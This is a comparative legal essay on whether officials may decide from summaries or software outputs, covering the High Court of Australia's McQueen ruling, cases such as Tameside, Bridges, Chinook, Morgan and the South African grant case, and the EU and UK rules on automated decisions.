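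The court held that the instruction was unlawful, with one judge dissenting. "Exceptional circumstances" was in effect an approximation of the public interest, so officials were making the judgement that Parliament had reserved for the minister. Three of the judges contrasted this with instructions from 2009, under which officials listed even the unpromising first requests in a schedule, with a short summary of each. The minister could then decide whether to look further, although a summary that short may tell him very little about a person's life.

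The same three judges approved Brennan's account of departments in *Peko-Wallsend*. They said it described the relationship that Parliament ordinarily has in mind when it gives a minister a discretion. The Federal Court ruled on McQueen four months before *Davis* came out, so its judges could not take *Davis* into account.

### The High Court's answer

Hawke's successor, Andrew Giles, appealed and agreed to pay McQueen's costs whatever the result. In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), all seven judges of the High Court of Australia ruled for the minister. Five of them, led by Chief Justice Gageler, gave joint reasons.

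The judges took Brennan's account as the general rule and asked whether this section was an exception. Parliament can expressly or implicitly require a minister to read particular documents. But this section does not prescribe a method for deciding whether there is "another reason", and in *Viane* the court had warned against "absolute rules" on the subject. The minister still had to read, identify, understand and evaluate the representations, as *Plaintiff M1/2021* required. The judges held that he could do this through a summary if it was accurate and gave a full account of the essential content.

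The judges dealt briefly with the points about liberty and merits review, which showed how much was at stake for McQueen but, in their view, had no bearing on how a minister might reach a conclusion. *Tickner* did not help McQueen either. The heritage Act in that case expressly required the minister to consider the attached representations, yet Chief Justice Black accepted that staff could summarise some of them.

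McQueen also argued that this particular summary was inadequate. He relied on Colvin's remark that nobody could get "the full sense and content" of the representations from it. The High Court of Australia replied that this is true of any summary, since all summaries leave things out. McQueen had not identified any error by the department or any representation it had omitted. The handwriting, the stronger language and the further details about his children were "matters of elaboration", and the summary contained the essential content without them.

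This convincingly answers most of the examples. It is less satisfying on the letter from McQueen's partner, because the date of her plea was a fact, not a matter of style. Still, the submission referred to the letter and gave its location, and McQueen's lawyers did not argue that its timing was essential to the case.

### Jagot and Beech-Jones

Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones reached the same result in separate reasons, which explain more clearly what future applicants must prove. The minister had a duty to consider the representations. To show that the minister breached it by missing something in them, an applicant must identify what was missed and show that it was so important, judged objectively, that the minister cannot be said to have considered the representations at all.

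The two judges listed differences between a summary and the originals that do not prove a failure to consider, whether alone or together:

- a point that the summary leaves out, whatever its importance
- fine differences of emphasis or degree
- different wording
- a different form, such as type in place of handwriting
- some loss of tone or emotional impact

Under the first item, an applicant who finds something missing must also show why it mattered. The item does not excuse the omission of an important point.

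They thought the Federal Court had confused the possibility that the originals would have given Hawke a "different impression" with proof that he had failed to bring an important matter to mind. They accepted that a minister might have to see photographs if representations used them to make their point, as in Black's example, but this would depend on the Act, how significant the photographs were and how well the summary dealt with them.

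They also found that the *Carltona* principle neither helped Hawke nor counted against him. Preparing a summary is not part of making the decision, so no official had exercised any part of the power on his behalf.

### Conditions for relying on a summary

The first step is always to read the Act, since it may require the minister to look at a document directly. If it does not, a minister may decide from a summary on these conditions:

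1. **The material suits a summary.** Financial records usually do. A photograph may not.
2. **The summary is accurate.** An official's mistake counts as the minister's mistake.
3. **It gives a full account of the essential content.** It may leave out detail and repetition, but not a fact or argument that gives the case its substance.
4. **The minister heeds any direction to read an original.** If the department asks the minister to look at a document, the minister must at least consider whether to do so.

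Suppose a minister decides the security guard's case personally, and an official reduces the guard's six-page letter to one page. The guard wrote that he had hit a man who was attacking a colleague. The summary fails the third condition if it mentions only a conviction for assault. It probably passes if it includes his explanation, even if it does not convey the shame in his account of that night.

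Three qualifications explain some of these conditions. The Federal Court of Australia set them out in *Carrascalao*, and the High Court repeated them in 2024. A seriously deficient summary can support an inference that the decision-making process was improper. A summary may also be inappropriate for a substantive argument that would lose its force when summarised. And if the summary advises the minister to consider a particular document, the minister has to take that advice into account.

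The qualification about force is the hardest to apply after *McQueen*. A legal argument gets its force from its steps, which a competent official can reproduce in fewer words. A plea to stay with one's children has force partly because of how the person puts it, but Jagot and Beech-Jones did not count some loss of emotional impact against a summary. An applicant therefore has a stronger case if the summary weakened an argument, for example by leaving out the evidence for it.

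The judges also differed somewhat on directions to read a document. The five judges treated such a direction as creating an obligation to consider reading the document. Jagot and Beech-Jones thought a direction might be superfluous, depending on what the summary had failed to convey. They added that a minister did not fail to consider the representations merely because the minister never wondered whether to look at the originals.

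*McQueen* makes evidence about how much time a minister had less useful to an applicant. Before 2024, proof that the minister could not have read the attachments might have been enough under this section. Now the applicant usually has to show that the minister did not have time to read even the summary, or that the summary was defective.

The High Court did not directly answer the Federal Court's comparison with a delegate. Its reading of the section might cover delegates too, because the section prescribes no method for them either. But Brennan justified the general rule partly by the "press of ministerial business", and an official whose main job is to decide visa cases can hardly rely on that. The case also did not settle whether a decision-maker may rely on a summary prepared by software instead of by the department.

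### Criticism and reply

McClure and Theodorakakos prefer the Federal Court's view and think *Tickner* was the better precedent. The High Court distinguished *Tickner* because the heritage Act used the word "consider" and the Migration Act did not. But all the judges accepted that the Migration Act implied a duty to consider, so the missing word should not matter much. This is a fair point, although it does not answer the High Court's other argument, that the *Tickner* judges themselves had allowed some summaries.

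Their argument about *Peko-Wallsend* is weaker. They say that the minister there could more readily rely on the land commissioner's report because the Act required it, whereas no Act required a summary of McQueen's representations. However, Gibbs and Brennan were discussing reliance on a departmental summary, which no Act had required either.

McClure and Theodorakakos also argue that the court gave too little weight to persuasion and to the consequences for the person. Jagot and Beech-Jones accepted that the consequences were grave, and they inferred a duty to consider the representations partly from this context. If the context helps to create the duty, it could also help to determine what the duty involves. The five judges did not really explain why it could not do both. Their best reason is probably that a duty to read "directly" but not completely would leave ministers unsure how much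 reading was enough.

The loss of merits review also troubles Janina Boughey, an administrative lawyer at the University of New South Wales. In *Departmental advice in ministerial decision-making* (2024), Boughey explains that ministers' decisions are usually excluded from merits review because they are highly political and the minister answers to parliament for them. McQueen's case did not seem especially political. A cynic might suspect that the minister took it over so that nobody could appeal to the tribunal, though Boughey hopes this is wrong. On this point, the High Court said only that the loss of review did not change how the minister could inform himself. McQueen did not ask it to decide whether avoiding the tribunal would be an improper purpose.

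Boughey regards the ruling as orthodox and is more concerned about what it assumes. Lord Diplock's reasoning makes sense if career officials give ministers expert and impartial advice. The royal commission on Robodebt found that officials' failure to give frank advice had helped the scheme to start and continue. A 2019 review of the federal public service and a 2023 report by the Victorian Ombudsman also described officials who worried too much about whether ministers would welcome their advice. All three linked the problem to insecure jobs and senior appointments that were not based on merit. Boughey does not suggest that the officials in McQueen's case behaved this way.

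The court's conditions partly address this concern. The five judges referred at one point to a summary that is "accurate, complete and fair", and a minister who relies on a misleading one may lose the case. But the applicant has to find the defect and show that it concerned something essential. An official who wanted the minister to refuse could include every important fact and still arrange the facts so that refusal looked obvious. An applicant who could point only to differences of emphasis would struggle to prove that the minister had failed to consider the representations.

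## 2020 to 2026: how courts in other countries treat officials who rely on software

*McQueen* left open whether a decision-maker may rely on a summary that software has prepared. Courts in England, Canada and South Africa have dealt more with software, in suits over programs that picked faces out of crowds, arranged visa files and checked bank accounts. Judges there apply their own rules rather than asking, at least in those words, whether the official engaged in an active intellectual process. Some of these rules predate software, and a few apply to the software itself.

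### A minister who did not find out enough

The English duty to inquire comes from a dispute about grammar schools, which Huq (2026) retells in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. The council in Tameside, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, and the Secretary of State for Education had approved the scheme. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It then had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The minister doubted that the council could do this in time, considered its decision unreasonable and used the Education Act 1944 to order it back to the old scheme.

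The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, ruled against the minister in 1976. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. A minister could think the selection procedure unsatisfactory without answering that question. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

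In *Peko-Wallsend* the relevant letters were already in the department's files, but in *Tameside* the minister had apparently never collected the information. He could therefore have read everything in front of him carefully and still acted unlawfully.

Later cases limit the duty. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), distant relatives of Richard III complained that the government had not consulted widely enough about where to rebury him. The court held that it is mainly for the public authority to decide what to ask and how far to pursue it. A judge cannot intervene merely because further inquiries would have been sensible or desirable. The claimant must show that no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had, a test known as the *Wednesbury* standard after a 1947 case. In *Balajigari* (2019), an immigration case, the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's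 discretion, the more important it is that the authority has the relevant information.

The duty would give the security guard an argument even if the officer had spent an hour on the case instead of fifty seconds. If the officer did not know how often the program's recommendations were wrong, the guard could argue that the officer needed this information to decide how far to trust the recommendation, and that no reasonable licensing department would have gone ahead without it.

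### Officers who checked every match

In *Bridges*, the best-known English case on police software, a person made the final decision. South Wales Police used live facial recognition in public places about 70 times, according to *Bridges v South Wales Police* by the claimant's solicitor, Goulding (2021). The cameras scanned Ed Bridges twice, once at a protest. Privacy Laws & Business' *Court of Appeal decides partially in favour of Bridges* explains that the software compared passing faces with a watchlist and produced an alert when it found a possible match. Somebody, usually a police officer, then looked at the images and decided whether to intervene. Bridges was not on a watchlist, and the system deleted his image almost at once.

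One of his complaints relied on the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The trial judges thought the police had complied. They saw no specific reason to assume that the software worked less well on women or on people from ethnic minorities, as the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* records. They also said that a human check on each match might serve as a "fail-safe" against bias.

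The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020. The police had never satisfied themselves, directly or through independent testing, that the program was free of unacceptable bias. The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges found that understandable, but held that it did not relieve the police of their own duty. The officer's check was not enough either, because the duty concerned what the police did before relying on the system, and people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

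An example with invented figures shows why a careful officer could not have found the problem. The cameras scan 10,000 men and 2,000 women, and the program wrongly flags 20 of each. The officer correctly rejects all 40 alerts and sees as many mistakes for men as for women, but the error rate is 0.2 per cent for men and 1 per cent for women. Calculating those rates requires knowing how many men and women were scanned. The police could not work that out afterwards, because the system deleted the images of everyone it had not matched.

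Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was. The court reasoned that the equality duty governs how a decision is made, whatever its outcome. In *PSED*, Goudie (2020) summarises the court's view that good processes tend to produce better-informed decisions and, even when they don't, make authorities accountable to the public. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, see the question of who has to prove bias as the central issue in the case and welcome the court's guidance on it.

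However, *Bridges* depends on a statute that requires UK public authorities to consider discrimination in advance. Australian federal law has no similar general duty. A claimant who complains that a system is equally inaccurate for everyone has to rely on the common law.

### How far the inquiry must go

Article 22C of the UK's data protection regime reserves its specific safeguards for decisions based solely on automated processing, so the common law matters most where an official signs what a system recommends. Huq argues that the duty to inquire applies to these officials and covers more than the facts of the individual case. Where an authority relies substantially on an AI system, the system's suitability and reliability may be central to whether the decision is rational. How much the authority has to find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the output.

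Paul Craig, whose textbook *Administrative Law* Huq cites, doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is demanding enough. He suggests that courts should review decisions more closely where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate because what counts as necessary information already varies with the circumstances.

Huq and Craig would agree about a department that had tested nothing, but their disagreement matters when a department has done only a little testing. Suppose it ran the licensing program on 500 old cases and found that it agreed with officers in most of them, but never checked the cases where a guard had sent in an explanation. On Huq's approach, a judge could call further tests desirable and still be unable to say that no reasonable department would have stopped there. On Craig's approach, the judge could decide that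 the testing was inadequate for a system that takes away people's jobs. Huq's approach is easier to fit into existing law, but it gives departments a good deal of latitude to test badly. A court could have to choose between the two approaches in a case about the Home Office's tools for asylum claims, which are the subject of the Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026).

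Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, had moved some way towards the same idea a year earlier. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, Sales (2025) suggested that courts could use "a Tameside-style duty" to make an authority examine the risk of bias in a system it chooses. He also worried that officials with a discretion would come to "rely unthinkingly upon an algorithmic result", which could amount to fettering the discretion or improperly delegating it. Using the system could be lawful if the official can show that their oversight was meaningful and not a token gesture, that they had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they considered all the relevant data.

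The last condition looks stricter than Australian law. If the official must personally consider all the data, a summary saves no time, whereas *McQueen* allows a minister to work from a good summary. Sales probably did not mean that every official must open every attachment, and his lecture is not binding. But he also mentions competence, which Australian judges have not had to discuss. An officer may be free to reject a score but lack the training to know when to reject it.

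When a court reviews whether the official took the right matters into account, Sales would have it ask whether they considered:

- how the inputs relate to the purpose of the decision
- how accurately the system performs in live use
- how important the factors are that the system leaves out
- how uncertain the causal link is between the inputs and the prediction

A caseworker could hardly answer the second and fourth of these without help from whoever runs the system. English law gives a reason why that help has to reach the caseworker. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava, the Court of Appeal refused to treat a minister as having considered something that only civil servants knew. By the same reasoning, the officer who signs the cancellation has not considered a warning about the program if only the department's data team knows of it.

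Sales acknowledged that such a case would be hard to run. Judicial review in England normally involves no oral evidence and no general disclosure of documents, and a claimant has at most three months to bring a claim. He suggested extending the time limit where a system is opaque, and requiring the authority to be candid about the system before the claim begins. If there are signs of a systemic fault, the court could make the authority explain how the system works, since only the authority has the information.

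### Canada: the reasons come first

Canadian courts mostly look for the official's thinking in the written reasons. The Supreme Court set out the method in *Vavilov* (2019), a case about an official's decision to cancel a man's citizenship certificate. A judge reviewing a decision for reasonableness starts with the reasons and asks whether they follow a rational line of analysis and whether the facts and the law can support the result. The judge may not supply a justification that the official didn't give.

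One part of *Vavilov* comes close to the Australian requirement. If an official fails to "meaningfully grapple with key issues or central arguments", the court may doubt that the official was alert to the matter. A Canadian applicant can succeed by showing that the reasons do not respond to an issue or argument, without having to prove as a fact, as an Australian applicant must, that the official did not consider it.

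Canada's immigration department uses a program called Chinook to help visa officers get through large numbers of applications. It takes information from the department's main case system and presents it in a more convenient form, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. The department says Chinook contains no decision-making algorithms and neither makes nor recommends decisions. An official told parliamentarians in June 2022 that it is "just a processing tool" (openparliament.ca, 2022).

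The parties used *Ocran* (2022) as a test case about the record, the documents that the department must send to the court. If an officer works in Chinook, a complete record might have to include what Chinook displayed. The court dismissed the case on 10 February 2022 without deciding that question. According to the Government of Canada's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), the issue was not in direct dispute, and the court "properly" focused on the officer's decision rather than the administrative tools. The same document confirms that Chinook can attach indicators and word flags to an application. The department does not track their use overall, but any used on an individual file would appear in the officer's notes.

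The challenge that later judges usually cite is the Federal Court case *Majid Haghshenas v. The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023). An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused Haghshenas, an Iranian, a work permit because he was not satisfied that Haghshenas would leave Canada at the end of his stay. Haghshenas argued that the Chinook software was a form of AI, that its reliability was in doubt, and that fairness entitled him to know how the officer had used it.

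Justice Brown rejected this. He accepted that the decision "had input assembled by artificial intelligence" but found on the evidence that a visa officer had made it, according to a passage quoted on BC Injury Law, a legal blog. He therefore considered the use of AI irrelevant to the questions before him, which were whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* reports that he thought holding otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

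Justice Brown's result was sensible on the evidence he had, but it goes too far as a general rule. *Vavilov* requires judges to examine the reasoning process as well as the outcome, and a tool that selects what an officer sees can affect that process. His reference to AI also seems inconsistent with the department's own account that Chinook merely rearranges information. Nobody seems to have needed to resolve the inconsistency, because it made no difference on his approach.

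Afzal Raja, whose work permit the department had refused in the same month, made the more promising argument that relying on an "efficiency-enhancing tool" undermined the reasonableness of the officer's decision. The International Bar Association article accepts that this argument could succeed in the right case. Officers must still consider an application fully, and a decision may be unreasonable if the tool showed the officer only part of it. That is almost the rule in *McQueen*, applied to what an officer sees on a screen instead of to a departmental summary. An applicant would have to show what was in the file, what the officer's screen left out, and why the omission mattered.

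Most applicants have had nothing of the kind. In *Kumar*, the officer's notes mentioned help from "Chinook 3+" without further explanation, and the court followed *Haghshenas* and dismissed the case, according to HR Insider's *Is a decision maker's use of AI unfair*. Another applicant read the notes as showing that Chinook 3+ had decided before the officer opened the file. The Federal Court replied that the effect of this observation was "far from clear" and invited speculation. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), a woman seeking an open work permit also relied on concerns about AI, which Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* classes as speculative.

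In *Mehrara* (2024), an officer refused a study permit to Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian citizen with a place on a master's course at Royal Roads University. Justice Battista of the Federal Court found the refusal unreasonable because the reasons did not respond adequately to her case, but rejected her arguments that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion and that she had been told too little about its role. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes how much an applicant is entitled to know about the tool as "not much at all".

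Under these rulings, a judge will not order the department to produce the tool's inputs based on speculation, but an applicant who hasn't seen the inputs can only speculate. In *Decisions made by AI*, a litigator's guide to such challenges, Falco (2025) reported in May 2025 that demands for this material had so far failed, but he expected one to succeed eventually. He also suggested arguing that people have a legitimate expectation of human oversight, an argument no court had yet considered.

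The Canadian method works well as long as the officer writes the reasons. In *Mehrara* the judge could see from a few inadequate lines that something had gone wrong, and the cause hardly mattered. But a language model can write reasons that mention every argument in the file, so a court that reads only the reasons might uphold a decision that no officer had thought about. The court could discover this only from evidence about the tool.

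### The United States: a duty that few can enforce

American law has long required an official who decides a matter on evidence to consider that evidence, but it also makes this requirement very difficult to enforce. Both rules come from a livestock dispute that reached the Supreme Court four times between 1936 and 1941.

In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, fixed the maximum fees that agents could charge for selling animals at the Kansas City stockyards. The statute entitled the agents to a "full hearing". They alleged that Wallace had neither heard nor read the evidence and had only talked to his staff. In *Morgan v United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that, if this was true, they had not had their hearing. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could take, sift and analyse the evidence, but the person who made the decision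 had to "consider and appraise" it.

The case went back to the trial court, where Wallace testified. He had dipped into the record of more than 10,000 pages to get the gist, read the agents' written arguments and discussed the matter with officials. He explained that his order represented "my own independent reactions to the findings" of his department's Bureau of Animal Industry.

An Australian judge applying *Tickner* might have considered that answer relevant. In 1938 the Supreme Court declined to pursue it, holding that courts should not probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required. The agents still won, because the officials who had argued the government's side had also prepared the findings that Wallace adopted, and the agents had never had a chance to see and answer those findings.

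After Wallace made a new order, the agents questioned him again about how he had studied the record. In the last of the four cases, *United States v Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary should never have had to answer these questions. A court would not question a judge about how he reached a judgment, and it owed officials the same respect.

Officials still have a duty to consider the evidence, but American courts presume that they have done so. In *Overton Park* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed officials to be questioned where there is "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", or where they left no findings that a court could review. A quick decision is not normally enough to justify questioning. In a 1974 case about vitamin regulations, a new head of the Food and Drug Administration had signed the rules within about two weeks of taking office, although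 the record had taken years to build. A federal appeals court would not let the challengers question him about whether he had considered their objections. In *Carrascalao*, by contrast, the judges counted the minutes between two emails and used the minister's silence to support their inference. An American court would probably have stopped that inquiry much earlier.

The *Morgan* rule also protects an official who signs a program's recommendation, as long as the agency's record contains reasons and evidence that can support the decision. People contesting a decision therefore have a better chance if they challenge the tool or the procedure. In Houston, teachers faced dismissal partly because of scores that a private company calculated with secret software. In 2017 a federal judge let their claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that the scores were right. The claim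 relied on due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, and it would have made no difference if the school board had thought hard about every score. Like the agents who won in 1938, the teachers objected that they could not answer the material that counted against them.

### South Africa: an automated test of poverty

In the South African case, no official was involved closely enough in individual claims to be accused of failing to consider them. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, for working-age adults with almost no money. It now pays R370 a month. To qualify, a claimant must have no more than R624 a month in income or financial support, which the social security agency checks automatically against government databases and bank records.

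The High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025) describes what the checks could not detect. The bank check added up a month's deposits into an account, whatever they were for. Suppose a woman with no job or other income receives R700 from her sister to buy medicine for their mother. The deposit is above R624, so the system treats her as having sufficient means. The database checks looked for applicants' names in tax, student aid, unemployment insurance and population records. The parties accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on them long after their circumstances had changed.

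Merits review could not easily correct this. An appeal could not include any evidence that was not in the original application, so the woman could not explain the deposit. The government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that campaigners later put the databases' error rate at 33 per cent and the rejection rate on appeal at 99 per cent. The high rejection rate is not surprising if the appeal could only reconsider the same information.

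Justice Twala held in January 2025 that "income" meant regular money from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" meant regular money to which the person had a legal right. On that reading, using the bank check meant deciding a different question from the one in the regulations. Lord Diplock found the same error in *Tameside*, but here it was repeated for millions of people. It also resembles the error in Robodebt, where the government used an annual average in place of what a person had earned in a particular fortnight.

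The National Treasury argued that, with so many claimants and so much public money involved, the state needed safeguards against fraud, and that no other method could show a person's means as reliably as bank records. It said wrongly excluded people could use a wider appeal. Twala accepted that safeguards were necessary, but not ones that kept out people who were entitled to the grant. He found it "incomprehensible" that the government kept using databases it knew to be inaccurate without checking why a claimant's name appeared in them. He declared the database and bank checks unconstitutional and invalid, along with the rule that people could apply only online and the ban on new evidence.

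He also found that the government had used the checks for the ulterior purpose of saving money. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when new regulations took effect in April 2022. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes the fall to the digital process. But the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so software cannot account for all of it. Gaffley also says, with better support, that the case does not make automated decisions unlawful in themselves.

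The government appealed, and under South African procedure an appeal ordinarily suspends the order. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, it warned that expanding the grant as Twala had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online, Damons (2026) reported from the court in *South Africa*. They reserved judgment. Three months later they had still not ruled, and the department responsible for the grant was holding back its plan for a permanent replacement until they did, according to Damons (2026) in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*.

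The appeal court could agree that the checks were inaccurate and still think the remedy was too broad. Without the databases and the bank records, the agency would have only a person's own declaration and a questionnaire. The claimants had proposed, as an alternative, that the agency ignore the bank check's results until it had corrected the faults and satisfied the court.

### The same decision in five legal systems

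The courts in these countries would look at quite different things if the security guard's case came before them.

| | What the court asks of the official | What the court asks about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Did the official read, identify, understand and evaluate what the Act required? | Little so far, except that a summary must be accurate and contain the essential content |
| England | Did the official consider what the law required, and take reasonable steps to get the necessary information? | Whether the authority checked it for bias and, if Huq is right, whether it is suitable and reliable |
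| Canada | Do the reasons respond to the main facts and arguments? | Usually nothing, unless the applicant can show that it kept something from the officer |
| United States | Did the official consider the evidence? The court presumes so | Whether the record supports the result, and sometimes whether the person could check it |
| South Africa | In the grant case, almost nothing, because the checks were automatic | Whether the rules that impose it are reasonable, and whether it measures what the law requires |

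The fifty seconds in the computer log would help the guard most in Australia, where a court will compare the time available with the work the law required. In the United States, the log would probably not justify even questioning the officer. A Canadian court would give the log much less weight than whether the reasons addressed the guard's letter, so a guard who received two lines of standard text might do better in Canada than in Australia.

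Given proof that the program often confuses people with similar names, an English court could ask why the department had not found this out, and a South African court could ask whether any rule that made officers use the program was reasonable. Australian law allows such questions only in narrow circumstances. In *SZIAI* (2009), the High Court accepted that a failure to make "an obvious inquiry about a critical fact" might sometimes be a jurisdictional error, if the fact was easy to find out. That could cover an officer who did not check whether the conviction belonged to the guard. It would be hard to extend to the general accuracy of a program, which is seldom easy to establish and is not a fact about the guard.

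The duty to evaluate might allow an Australian court to go further, but under the Act that duty applies to the guard's letter. The program's recommendation is usually the department's own addition, so an officer who misjudges its reliability has not, for that reason alone, overlooked a mandatory relevant consideration. The guard would have to connect that mistake to the officer's evaluation of the letter, for example by showing that the officer discounted the explanation in it because the program had already rated the guard a high risk, and did not know that the rating took no account of explanations.

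## 2018 to 2026: statutes that require a person to take part

In most of those cases, judges applied general rules about official decisions to whatever software the official used. European data protection law has specific rules for decisions that a program makes without a person, which restrict some of these decisions or give people extra rights when they are made. An agency can avoid those rules by showing that somebody took part in the decision, but this does not show that the person considered what they should have.

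### Article 22 and its exceptions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to companies and public authorities since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case.

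In principle, Article 22 prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The prohibition applies even if the person has not objected. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate somebody, for example by predicting their health or reliability.

An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. A government agency will usually need the last exception. The CJEU held that the authorising law must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and challenge the decision. An Australian deeming provision that only allows a department to use computer programs would therefore not be enough in an EU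 country.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a person makes the decision with help from a program. This is the easiest way to avoid the article, and it gives organisations a reason to put somebody at the end of the process. European regulators anticipated this. Their guidelines require human intervention to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", as cited in *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, a body that works with London councils on technology. The regulation itself does not include those words.

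### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. It assumes that a person will behave much as others with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and to erase some that she thought was wrong. The company told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

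OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, lost, and went to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused loans to consumers with poor scores in almost all cases. The score therefore played a "determining role", even though the bank formally made its own decision afterwards.

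The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had decided nothing. The bank could not explain it either, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had produced it. OQ could have asked both without learning why she had been turned down.

The CJEU treated the score itself as the decision and did not examine how carefully bank staff read the applications. No person was involved in producing the score, so a signature at the bank could not take it outside Article 22. This makes the pattern of decisions more important than what one employee thought. Suppose officers in an EU licensing department cancelled 98 of every 100 licences that an outside company's program had rated high risk. An Australian court would still want proof about the security guard's own case, since officers may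 have read everything in some of those 98 cases. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the pattern would be good evidence that the rating was the decision.

A high rate of agreement with a score does not show whether officers checked it and found it usually right or never checked it at all. Either way, the person affected by the score, whom the ruling is meant to protect, needs an explanation of it.

It is less clear how far the ruling extends to a department that runs its own program. The judges referred specifically to a three-party situation, in which one company produced the score and another used it. A single department holds both the power to decide and the information about the program, so the gap that worried the judges is smaller. A court could still find that the rating determined the outcome, but only by extending the judges' reasoning. The judges also gave no percentage at which a lender starts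 to draw "strongly" on a score.

The ruling did not prohibit credit scoring. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether German law authorised it. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulated the use of a score but not its creation.

A later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), concerns what the person is entitled to know. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026), people have a right to a genuine explanation of the logic and result of an automated decision, and a complex description of the algorithm is not enough on its own. A company in SCHUFA's position must therefore give an explanation the applicant can understand. Neither ruling settles how much work a human reviewer must do before a decision stops being solely automated.

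### The United Kingdom changes the default

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles came into force on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, 2026).

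The new articles appear in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The article does not define meaningful involvement.

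An organisation may now make significant decisions without a person for most purposes. Article 22B still restricts those that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. For the rest, Article 22C requires the organisation to:

- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations about it
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest it.

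Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that a particular kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could therefore settle by regulation a question that a court would otherwise have to decide from evidence.

The ICO gave its own interpretation in draft guidance in March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) advises that the person involved should:

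- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

They should do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody has been involved in the decisions that go unchecked. The person must also act before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement in its decisions. The ICO also tells organisations to keep a record of what the person did.

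These criteria are stricter than the word "meaningful" might suggest, but they are not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO planned to publish a final version afterwards (ICO, 2026). Regulations also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the law firm Burges Salmon expected later in 2026. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reported evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

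### The gap for assisted decisions

The ICO lists approving or refusing a licence among decisions with a legal effect, and cancelling one would surely count too. But the four safeguards in Article 22C apply only if no person was meaningfully involved, so the guard can have fewer rights under it when the officer takes more care. If the officer signed after fifty seconds without looking at the data, the decision was probably solely automated and the guard has all four rights, but the guard has none of them under Article 22C if the officer spent twenty minutes checking the program's rating and then followed it.

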